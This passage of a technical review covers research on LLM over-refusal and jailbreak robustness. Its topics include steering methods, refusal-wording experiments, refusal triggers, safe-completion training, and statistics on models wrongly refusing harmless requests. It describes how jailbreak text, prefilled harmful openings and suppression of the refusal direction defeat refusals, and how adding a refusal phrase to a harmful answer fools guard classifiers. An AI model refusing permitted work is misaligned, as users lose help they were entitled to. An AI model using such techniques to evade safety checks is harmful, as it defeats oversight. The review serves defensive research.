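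All three remedies made four Llama models answer more safe prompts, but also more unsafe ones. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, reducing attention raised the share of safe prompts answered from 86.8% to 96.4% and the share of unsafe prompts answered from 28.5% to 44.0%. Rephrasing did better on both measures, with 97.5% of safe prompts and 32.0% of unsafe prompts answered.

Converting these figures to d′ further distinguishes the remedies. Rephrasing raised d′ in every model, by about 0.4 to 0.8. Reducing attention changed it by between −0.1 and 0.3, so it worked mostly by raising the threshold for refusal. These estimates are rough because, at the lowest false refusal rates, they depend on a handful of the 340 safe prompts. But they show that two remedies can perform equally well on harmless requests and still differ greatly in how many harmful requests they let through.

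Yuan and colleagues didn't include adversarial prompts, on which rephrasing could be riskier than its d′ suggests. Rephrasing removes alarming words from a request, as many disguises do, so the model would have fewer signs that the underlying request was harmful.

### Steering and jailbreaks

Other remedies act on a model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to those activations to push the model towards some behaviour:

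h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation before steering, h′ is the activation after it, w is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. To reduce false refusals, researchers derive w from the difference between the model's activations when it answers harmless requests and its activations when it wrongly refuses them.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) asked whether such steering leaves proper refusals intact, including under jailbreaks. They tested five methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four methods added a vector. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, found one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, subtracted from the first the part it shared with the second, and removed the remaining direction from the model's activations. To help prevent overshooting, the researchers included plain harmful requests paired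 with refusals in the training examples for every method.

They then measured safety on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with and without jailbreak text that people had shared online. The safety score is 1 minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, so higher is safer. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Change in share of alarming-looking harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests: before, and change | Safety under jailbreaks: before, and change |
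|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97, −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55, −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95, −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, though safety on plain harmful requests mostly held. In the worst case, a method based on a linear classifier lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.25. General knowledge, mathematics and fluency were mostly preserved, so a developer who checked only those and plain harmful requests would probably have judged the steering safe.

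Methods that did more to reduce false refusals tended to lose more safety, but losing safety didn't always bring fewer false refusals. One method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score under jailbreaks by 0.19 and also reduced the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that the model answered by 21 percentage points. Partial orthogonalization generally gave a better balance between safety and false refusals, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score under jailbreaks by 0.25.

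These losses resemble the worked example, where relaxing refusals also led to larger losses on disguised requests, but a higher threshold can't be the whole explanation. Raising the threshold would lower z of the refusal rate by the same amount for every kind of request. If we treat the safety scores as refusal rates, the simplest steering method lowered z on Qwen-2.5-7B by about 0.56 for harmless requests, 0.40 for jailbroken ones and only 0.10 for plain harmful ones. The drop for jailbroken requests was closer to the drop for harmless requests than to the drop for plain harmful ones.

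Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations and found a likely reason. Harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did, so a vector that pushes the harmless region towards compliance will push disguised requests the same way. The training examples preserved refusals of plain harmful requests by including some, but they included no disguised ones. The plot reduces one layer of one model to two dimensions, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

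### Corrections that depend on the request

Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, got a different result with a method called Energy Landscape Steering. They recorded a model's activations as it responded to harmless and harmful requests. They classed activations as good if they came from helpful answers to harmless requests or refusals of harmful ones, and as bad if they came from false refusals or answers to harmful requests. They then trained a small separate network to assign each activation an energy, a score that is low for good activations and high for bad ones.

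While the model writes, the method changes its activations at each token:

h′ = h − η∇E(h)

E(h) is the energy of activation h, and ∇E(h) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Subtracting η∇E(h) from h moves the activation towards lower energy, and η sets the step size. Unlike a fixed vector, this correction can push one request towards an answer and another towards a refusal. It is therefore an attempt to raise d′, whereas ordinary steering may only change c.

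The table shows Jiang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including four earlier steering methods and a system prompt that stresses safety. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, using OR-Bench's hard prompts as the harmless requests.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Hard harmless requests answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 57.3% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
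| Safety system prompt | 2.3% | 41.0% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Surgical | 14.6% | 76.6% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| CAST | 10.9% | 70.3% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| AdaSteer | 13.5% | 81.1% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.1% | 77.3% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Energy Landscape Steering | 9.4% | 82.6% | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Energy Landscape Steering had the highest d′ and was the only steering method here that made the model answer fewer harmful requests. The system prompt changed the criterion most, in line with Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings. The prompt's effect on d′ depends on which harmless requests are used, so d′ values are comparable only when they come from the same requests. With OR-Bench's harmless requests, d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.8. With XSTest's safe prompts, it fell from 2.3 to 1.7, because the share of them that the model answered fell from 85.2% to 37.6%.

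The gain was largest in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused far too much. The new method raised the share of hard harmless prompts the model answered from 14.8% to 78.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.6% to 2.5%. The method helped less with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with weak refusals, which answered 61.5% of harmful requests before and 54.7% afterwards.

The jailbreak results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the opposite of Goyal and Daumé's for the same model. The attack success rate fell on three of four adversarial tests, from 65.4% to 28.9% on HarmBench, from 67.5% to 20.7% on WildJailbreak and from 53.3% to 37.2% on a set of role-play attacks, and barely changed on the fourth, from 22.3% to 21.9%. The model also answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 97.6% compared with 94.0% before, so a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming easier to jailbreak.

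The two studies differ in at least two ways that could explain the disagreement. Energy Landscape Steering learned from cases where the model had answered harmful requests, whereas the training examples in Goyal and Daumé's study paired harmful requests only with refusals. Energy Landscape Steering also adapts its correction to the current activation, while the other methods apply the same change every time. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes without a test that varies them one at a time.

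The better result warrants caution, partly because Jiang and colleagues labelled their training responses by searching for stock refusal phrases, which is a poor way to recognise a harmful answer. They acknowledge that the small network may need retraining to adapt to new kinds of attack, although it did well on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which it hadn't seen in training. Goyal and Daumé have a similar worry about any steering method tuned on known jailbreaks. Tests on existing attack prompts can't show how the method would fare against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

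Retraining can also improve resistance, but it can lower scores on other tests. In the same comparison, supervised fine-tuning combined with training against an attacker that kept inventing new prompts cut attack success to 22.1% on HarmBench and 24.0% on WildJailbreak. The model became slightly less willing to answer harmless XSTest prompts, answering 92.0% of them, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 62.3%. Energy Landscape Steering left that score unchanged. Other training methods try to improve how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, for instance by teaching it only the reasons for a refusal.

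### Combining both errors in one score

A benchmark that measures only how often a model refuses harmful requests would give its top score to a model that refused everything. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

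The index draws on five evaluations. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, the company's own, tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't do well just by refusing whole topics.

An average of this kind mixes d′ and c. In a simple arithmetic version, with weight w on refusals, the score would be

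score = w × H + (1 − w) × (1 − FA)

With equal weights, the strict and relaxed settings from the worked example tie at 87.5%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the strict setting scores 90% and the relaxed one 85%, although both tell requests apart equally well. The setting with better discrimination scores 95% under either weighting. The criterion that maximises this score is

c = −ln(w / (1 − w)) / d′

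For w = 2/3 and a d′ of 2.49, the best criterion c is about −0.28, so the model should refuse somewhat more readily than it would under equal weights. As d′ rises, the best c moves closer to 0, because a model that tells requests apart well has less need to err on the side of refusing.

Adversarial tests also change the ranking. If half of the harmful requests in the example carry the one-unit disguise, the two settings no longer tie under equal weights, and the strict one scores 82% to the relaxed one's 78%. Tests that use only plain requests understate the loss of safety from relaxing refusals, as they did in Goyal and Daumé's experiments.

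Artificial Analysis limited this version of the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive hacking, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. It left out matters of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This makes the extra weight on refusals easier to defend, but it also makes the index less informative about ambiguous requests, where developers have the most reason to relax refusals.

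How a benchmark treats outside filters can also affect a combined score. On the original FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a harm score of 0 when a provider's filter blocks an adversarial prompt, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A provider with an overzealous filter therefore gets credit for the attacks it blocks and no penalty for the harmless requests it blocks. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of FORTRESS, which may treat blocked prompts differently. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so their scores may reflect outside filters. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so their scores depend only on the models' own refusals.

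## How the wording of refusals in training affects robustness

Many training sets contain example refusals that open with the same few apologies, which encourages models to refuse in uniform wording. To test whether this uniformity protects a model, researchers have reworded the examples and trained otherwise identical models on each version. In these experiments, a standard opening adds little resistance to jailbreaks and causes many false refusals.

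### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They also made base models start their answers to harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot". Only 2.1% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 1.0% of Gemma-7B's were then harmful, although both models usually complied without that opening. A model without safety training usually continues a refusal once it has begun one, because ordinary text continues that way.

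Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing just its first token, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This works even if the rest of the answer would be certain to follow that token. Ordinary training does little to make those later tokens less probable. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful beginnings that reinforcement learning would penalise.

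The weakness appears when the model's answer doesn't open with its usual refusal. When an answer began with five tokens of harmful text, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer at varying points, and the rate fell to 2.8%. The success rate of attack text found by automated search fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The new examples apparently kept the stock refusal wording, so the gain probably came from varying where the model refuses.

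*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this shallowness to models' tendency to generate tokens that fit the ones before them. However, a model may still detect harm after it has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a partly written answer, the activations at that point clearly separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grows as the answer gets longer.

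*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an explicit assessment and a decision before its reply. The decision still comes early, but it no longer depends on the reply opening with an apology. This training changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most near the decision and hardly at all after it.

### Training on reasons alone

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim directly tested the effect of a refusal's opening. They split each example refusal into a formulaic statement that declines the request and a rationale that explains what is wrong with it. They then fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. A model trained on rationales alone still declined. For example, when asked how to blow up a house, it warned that this is illegal and dangerous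 and gave no instructions.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plain harmful requests, and the last column averages HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench.

| Training answers to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Jailbreak-style tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% | 25% |
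| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 2% | 21% |
| One of 15 statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% | 2% | not tested |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 2% | 4% | not tested |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% | not tested |

In one model, dropping the refusal statement from training raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%, while average harmful compliance on the jailbreak-style tests fell from 21% to 20%. The other three models answered 24 to 28 percentage points more of the safe prompts without the statement, and their jailbreak averages also fell by one point. Training on statements alone, the most formulaic approach, gave the worst jailbreak results in three of the four models. For Mistral-7B, the average was 27% with statements alone, compared with 15% with rationales alone.

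The rise on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6% is a possible drawback. The rise was only from 0% to 2% when Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as the judge, and it disappeared when they trained Llama on 2,048 harmful requests instead of 256. But Mistral trained on 512 harmful requests answered 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests without the statement and 3% with it, so the drawback may be real in some models. Even with the rise, Llama's discriminability (d′) improved from about 1.8 to 2.1, and to 2.6 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench.

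Rationales that named the requested act raised Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts to 80%, from 66% with rationales that referred only to "this kind of behavior". They also raised compliance with the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 5%. Length doesn't explain the benefit of rationales, because a one-sentence rationale, about as long as a refusal statement, still gave 74% compliance on XSTest.

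### How an opening becomes tied to alarming words

When refusals open with a fixed apology, the model can fit its training examples easily by relying on keywords. It has to predict the first token of the answer from the request alone, and words such as "kill" and "steal" are often enough to predict an apology because they are common in the harmful requests and rare in the ordinary ones. Training then does little to teach the model that killing a Python process is harmless. Predicting the words of a rationale requires more of the request's meaning, because they depend on what is wrong with the request.

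Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests, such as those about shooting photos or goals, fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose one of the other four words, compliance with those requests stayed between 88% and 90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when they paired the statement with "money", but also fell to 42% when they paired it with another word.

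A fixed opening can make a model refuse safe prompts even when the opening itself isn't a refusal. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts. Because the phrase opened the safety examples, it could mark a request as dangerous-looking, just as an apology does.

Kim and Kim also blanked out words one at a time in 79 safe XSTest prompts to see which mattered most to the first token of Llama's answer. After training with statements, risky words mattered most in 61% of the prompts, and words with little bearing on the meaning mattered most in another 30%. After training on rationales alone, meaningful parts of the request mattered most in 99%.

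Llama's openings also became much less predictable without the statement. On AdvBench, the entropy of the first token rose from 0.04 to 1.11, where 0 means complete certainty. Both versions refused 98% of these requests, so the extra variety was probably mostly in the wording. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can refuse consistently while varying how it words its refusals. However, Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, so it is unclear whether the less predictable openings would still lead to refusals under random sampling.

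The experiment isolates one cause of false refusals, but it doesn't show how much a commercial model would gain. The official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose training is far more extensive, already answers 85% of the safe XSTest prompts. The effect seems to persist in a larger model, since dropping the statement in the same small experiment raised the share of these prompts that Llama-3.1-70B answered from 50% to 75%.

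### Fifteen statements instead of one

If repetition causes the problem, varying the refusal statement should help. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions of the statement and paired them with the original rationales. The table compares compliance among models trained with the varied statements, the usual statement, and no statement.

| Model | Safe XSTest prompts: usual / 15 versions / none | AdvBench: usual / 15 versions / none |
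|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% / 55% / 71% | 2% / 2% / 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% / 63% / 75% | 1% / 10% / 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% / 44% / 68% | 1% / 6% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 43% / 65% | 2% / 4% / 3% |

In every model, varying the statement helped less than removing it. Varying it also made Mistral and Gemma answer harmful requests more often, and Gemma did not improve on XSTest. Uniform wording therefore contributed somewhat to safety in two of the four models, at least on plain requests. Kim and Kim didn't run the jailbreak-style tests on these versions.

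One possible reason is that the 15 refusal statements vary arbitrarily. The model cannot predict from a request which one to use, and each appears in only about 17 of the 256 examples. Rationales vary even more, but they depend on the request, so the model can learn from them what makes a request harmful. If this is right, a developer who wants varied refusals should work on varying the reasons before varying the wording of the apologies.

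### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Training can also tie refusals to words that aren't alarming. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". Fine-tuning pairs the whole text with a refusal, so the harmless parts can become associated with refusal too. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

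To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A version of Llama 3, modified to comply with requests, refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71.4% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless data. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests to resemble the originals less, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%. In another model, the harmless requests it refused were also closer in activation space to the triggers than those it answered.

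The proposed fix is to pair the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. Phrases such as "create a video" then appear in both refused and answered requests, so only the harmful intent predicts a refusal. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a form of fine-tuning, also used by Qi and colleagues, in which refusals follow an agreeable opening.

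| Training | Harmless data | Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | School maths problems refused | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Llama 3 | Alpaca | 96% | 95.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| | Triggers | 56% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 90% | 30.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| | Triggers | 75% | 0% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Agreeable opening, Llama 2 | Alpaca | 92% | 51.2% | 18.2% | 3.3% |
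| | Triggers | 39% | 1.0% | 25.1% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3 | Alpaca | 67% | 0% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| | Triggers | 18% | 0% | 25.3% | 9.7% |

In all four settings, the triggers reduced false refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench requests but also raised attack success. Only the Llama 2 tests used an actual jailbreak, which supplies the start of the model's answer. That attack succeeded on 47.6% of SORRY-Bench before the new training, and less often after training on either kind of data.

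Alpaca's lower attack success is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the model mostly learned to refuse requests of any kind, including 96% of school maths problems. The SORRY-Bench and harmless JailbreakBench figures can be used to calculate d′, a measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. It rose with the triggers in three settings but fell for Qwen2.5, from about 1.3 to 1.0. Xue and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, a rule that would misclassify the rationale-only refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment as successes.

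How closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones seems to control the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering ordinary requests. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on loosely reworded triggers instead of the originals, attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 4.2%, but refusals of ordinary requests from a dialogue dataset rose from 21.1% to 60.3%.

### Separating look-alike requests before safety training

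Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper at the ICLR conference, look for the cause in how the model represents requests before it learns to refuse. Training a model to refuse a harmful request x also changes its chance of refusing another request x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the model treats the two:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similar two requests are by how much a training step on one affects the model's output for the other. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and stayed high throughout safety training. Learning to refuse the harmful requests therefore also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

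A method called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement adds a stage before safety training. Using 500 harmful requests and 250 safe XSTest prompts, this stage trains the model to pull activations within each group together and push the two groups apart, most strongly where they are hardest to distinguish. It applies this training at a middle layer and keeps the later layers frozen. Ordinary safety training follows, using the same refusals as before.

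XSTest supplied training data, so OR-Bench is a fairer test. On its hard harmless prompts, the extra stage raised compliance from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B. The share of safe responses to harmful requests barely changed, from 95% to 94% for Qwen and from 93% to 91% for Llama. Adding the XSTest prompts to the safety training data instead raised Qwen's compliance only to 53% and left Llama's at 59%. After the extra stage, both models did worse on some knowledge tests, and a judge preferred their answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only about 46% of the time.

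Lu and colleagues didn't change the refusals' wording or uniformity, so stock wording doesn't make a high rate of false refusals inevitable. But the safety tests consisted mostly of plain requests, so they don't show whether harmful and harmless requests stay separated when a harmful one is disguised as harmless.

### Uniform refusals are easier to remove

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to delete its refusals instead of disguising a request. Refusals in many models depend heavily on a refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. Suppressing it makes the model comply. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links this concentration to repeated openings. When a training refusal begins with token r, the gradient at the model's last layer is

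g = Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the model's vector for token r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Training moves the activation in the direction opposite to g, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes the activation in much the same direction.

Labunets measures the spread of these pushes by their stable rank. For the opening tokens, stable rank equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if they divide evenly among four tokens. If 60% start with "I", it is only about 1.7, however varied the rest are, so 15 phrasings may be less diverse by this measure than they seem. In experiments on a model with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks and made refusals harder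 to remove.

Longer refusals can have a similar effect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that suppressing the refusal direction cut ordinary models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, while models trained to explain their refusals at length still refused more than 90% of the time. The latter models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5% to 1.3%. After the attack, they also wrote less coherently than ordinary models did, which suggests that refusing had become more entangled with their other abilities.

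Even when the refusals used in training open in varied ways, some of what refusal depends on may stay concentrated in a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that trace safety behaviour in some models to 50 attention heads, 5% of neurons or a single neuron. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings come from particular models and attacks, and that a localised refusal mechanism doesn't mean that safety as a whole is an add-on filter.

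### Guard models that mistake a refusal for safety

Stock refusals can also mislead guard models, the safety classifiers that many developers use to screen requests and answers for harm. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets that researchers use to train guards. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety, although an answer that contains one can still be harmful.

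Feng and colleagues found this shortcut in guards from several developers. Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer made some of them judge it safe, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Adding neutral sentences had much less effect on the guards trained on the two datasets. Guards whose training data included more varied safe answers, such as explanations of the harm and offers of other help, were much less vulnerable.

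Feng and colleagues reduced guard models' reliance on refusal phrases without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components. This cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. Many studies use guard models to score attacks, so a guard that relies on these phrases could make a model with stock refusals look safer than one that declines by giving reasons.

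### What standard wording contributes

Standard refusals are easy to recognise, which helps people who monitor a model and defences that act on its first tokens, including refusal-gated decoding. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the concentration of refusals in a few opening tokens as both a strength and a weakness, because attackers can target the same tokens. Results for Mistral and Gemma suggest that repeated wording may also help some models learn to refuse from a few hundred examples. These benefits are modest compared with the problem of false refusals, and the evidence that uniform wording improves resistance to jailbreaks is weak. Resistance seems to depend more on whether the model has learned what makes a request harmful and can refuse at any point in its answer.

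A developer who wants a recognisable refusal can put the refusal statement at the end of the rationale. When Kim and Kim did this, the four models kept roughly 40% to 85% of the XSTest gain that came from removing the statement, and they answered only 2% to 4% of the plain harmful requests. Nobody has yet reported how well models trained this way resist jailbreaks.

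## Training on the safety of the answer instead of refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. In August 2025 OpenAI described safe-completion training, which instead rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that is still safe. This relaxes some refusals, because the model helps with part of a request that it would have declined outright. It also makes the model more cautious with requests that look innocent, because the model withholds dangerous details from those answers too.

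### Why a choice between complying and refusing is brittle

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same technical values. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, answered it in full. The second asks more bluntly how to light the material. This time o3 reasoned that the user wanted help with an explosive device and refused in one sentence.

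Requests like this are called dual-use, because someone planning a firework display and someone building a bomb could both send them. If both send the same words, the model's discriminability (d′) for that request is 0, and changing the refusal criterion can't help it tell the two people apart. If 95 of every 100 people who ask are harmless, refusing turns away all 95, while answering gives the other 5 what they need. When a model must either refuse or answer, users also have a reason to reword their requests, since a small change in tone can turn a refusal into an answer.

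GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, declined to give the values even when the request looked innocent. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A display organiser can use that advice, but it gives little help to someone making a bomb.

### How safe-completion training works

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model discards unsafe examples. Each remaining example pairs the original prompt, without the policy, with the reasoning and answer, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules itself.

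The instructions ask for one of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without working instructions, if the content is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines, explains that this is theft and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

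Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer with a severe or definite violation gets a safety score of 0, one with a borderline violation gets a score between 0 and 1, and one with no violation gets 1. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. Invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect.

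| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the details, a borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The general guidance earns the highest reward, and the flat refusal earns almost as little as the dangerous answer. Under the formula for ideal training given earlier, with β = 0.1, these rewards would multiply the odds of the dangerous answer over the general guidance by about 0.0009, but would reduce its odds over the flat refusal much less, multiplying them by 0.37. The reward therefore protects best when the model can find a safe answer that is also useful.

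Training on the product can also trade some safety for helpfulness. If the safety model scored the borderline answer at 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.72, and training would favour it over the fully safe one. How much detail the trained model reveals depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy instead restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still politely refuse, even if the user asks only for general information that the policy would otherwise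 allow.

### Results by type of intent

The OpenAI team compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe completions.

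All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. A language model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, and graders judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. They rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: helpfulness |
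|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

In the controlled comparison, which gives the cleaner result, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer. These are the requests where choosing only between complying and refusing should work worst. Overall safety on malicious requests stayed about the same.

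The scoring scale explains the large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests. A flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and partial help or a suitable alternative scores 3. A model can gain a point or more without fulfilling the request, by explaining the danger or suggesting something lawful.

Human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, largely agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. Because the reviewers used their own judgment, these results are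 some evidence that the model had not merely learned to satisfy graders that apply OpenAI's policy.

### Do partial answers leak more?

Unlike a flat refusal, a partial answer gives the model many chances to include a harmful detail. Safe completions might therefore replace a few serious failures with many minor ones.

One result from the controlled pair fits this objection. On malicious requests about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues suggest the extra failures were probably of low severity.

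A reasoning model rated the severity of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. Severity fell mainly from high to low on malicious requests, and from moderate to low or negligible on benign and dual-use requests.

The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones that only looked dangerous. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so o3's rate of moderate and high-severity failures across all the prompts must have been more than 2.9 times as high. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model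 was about half a point more helpful.

The human ratings test the objection more directly because they cover all the answers. The shares rated "unsafe" and "borderline unsafe" both fell, whereas the borderline share should have risen if small leaks had replaced serious failures. The share rated clearly unsafe fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

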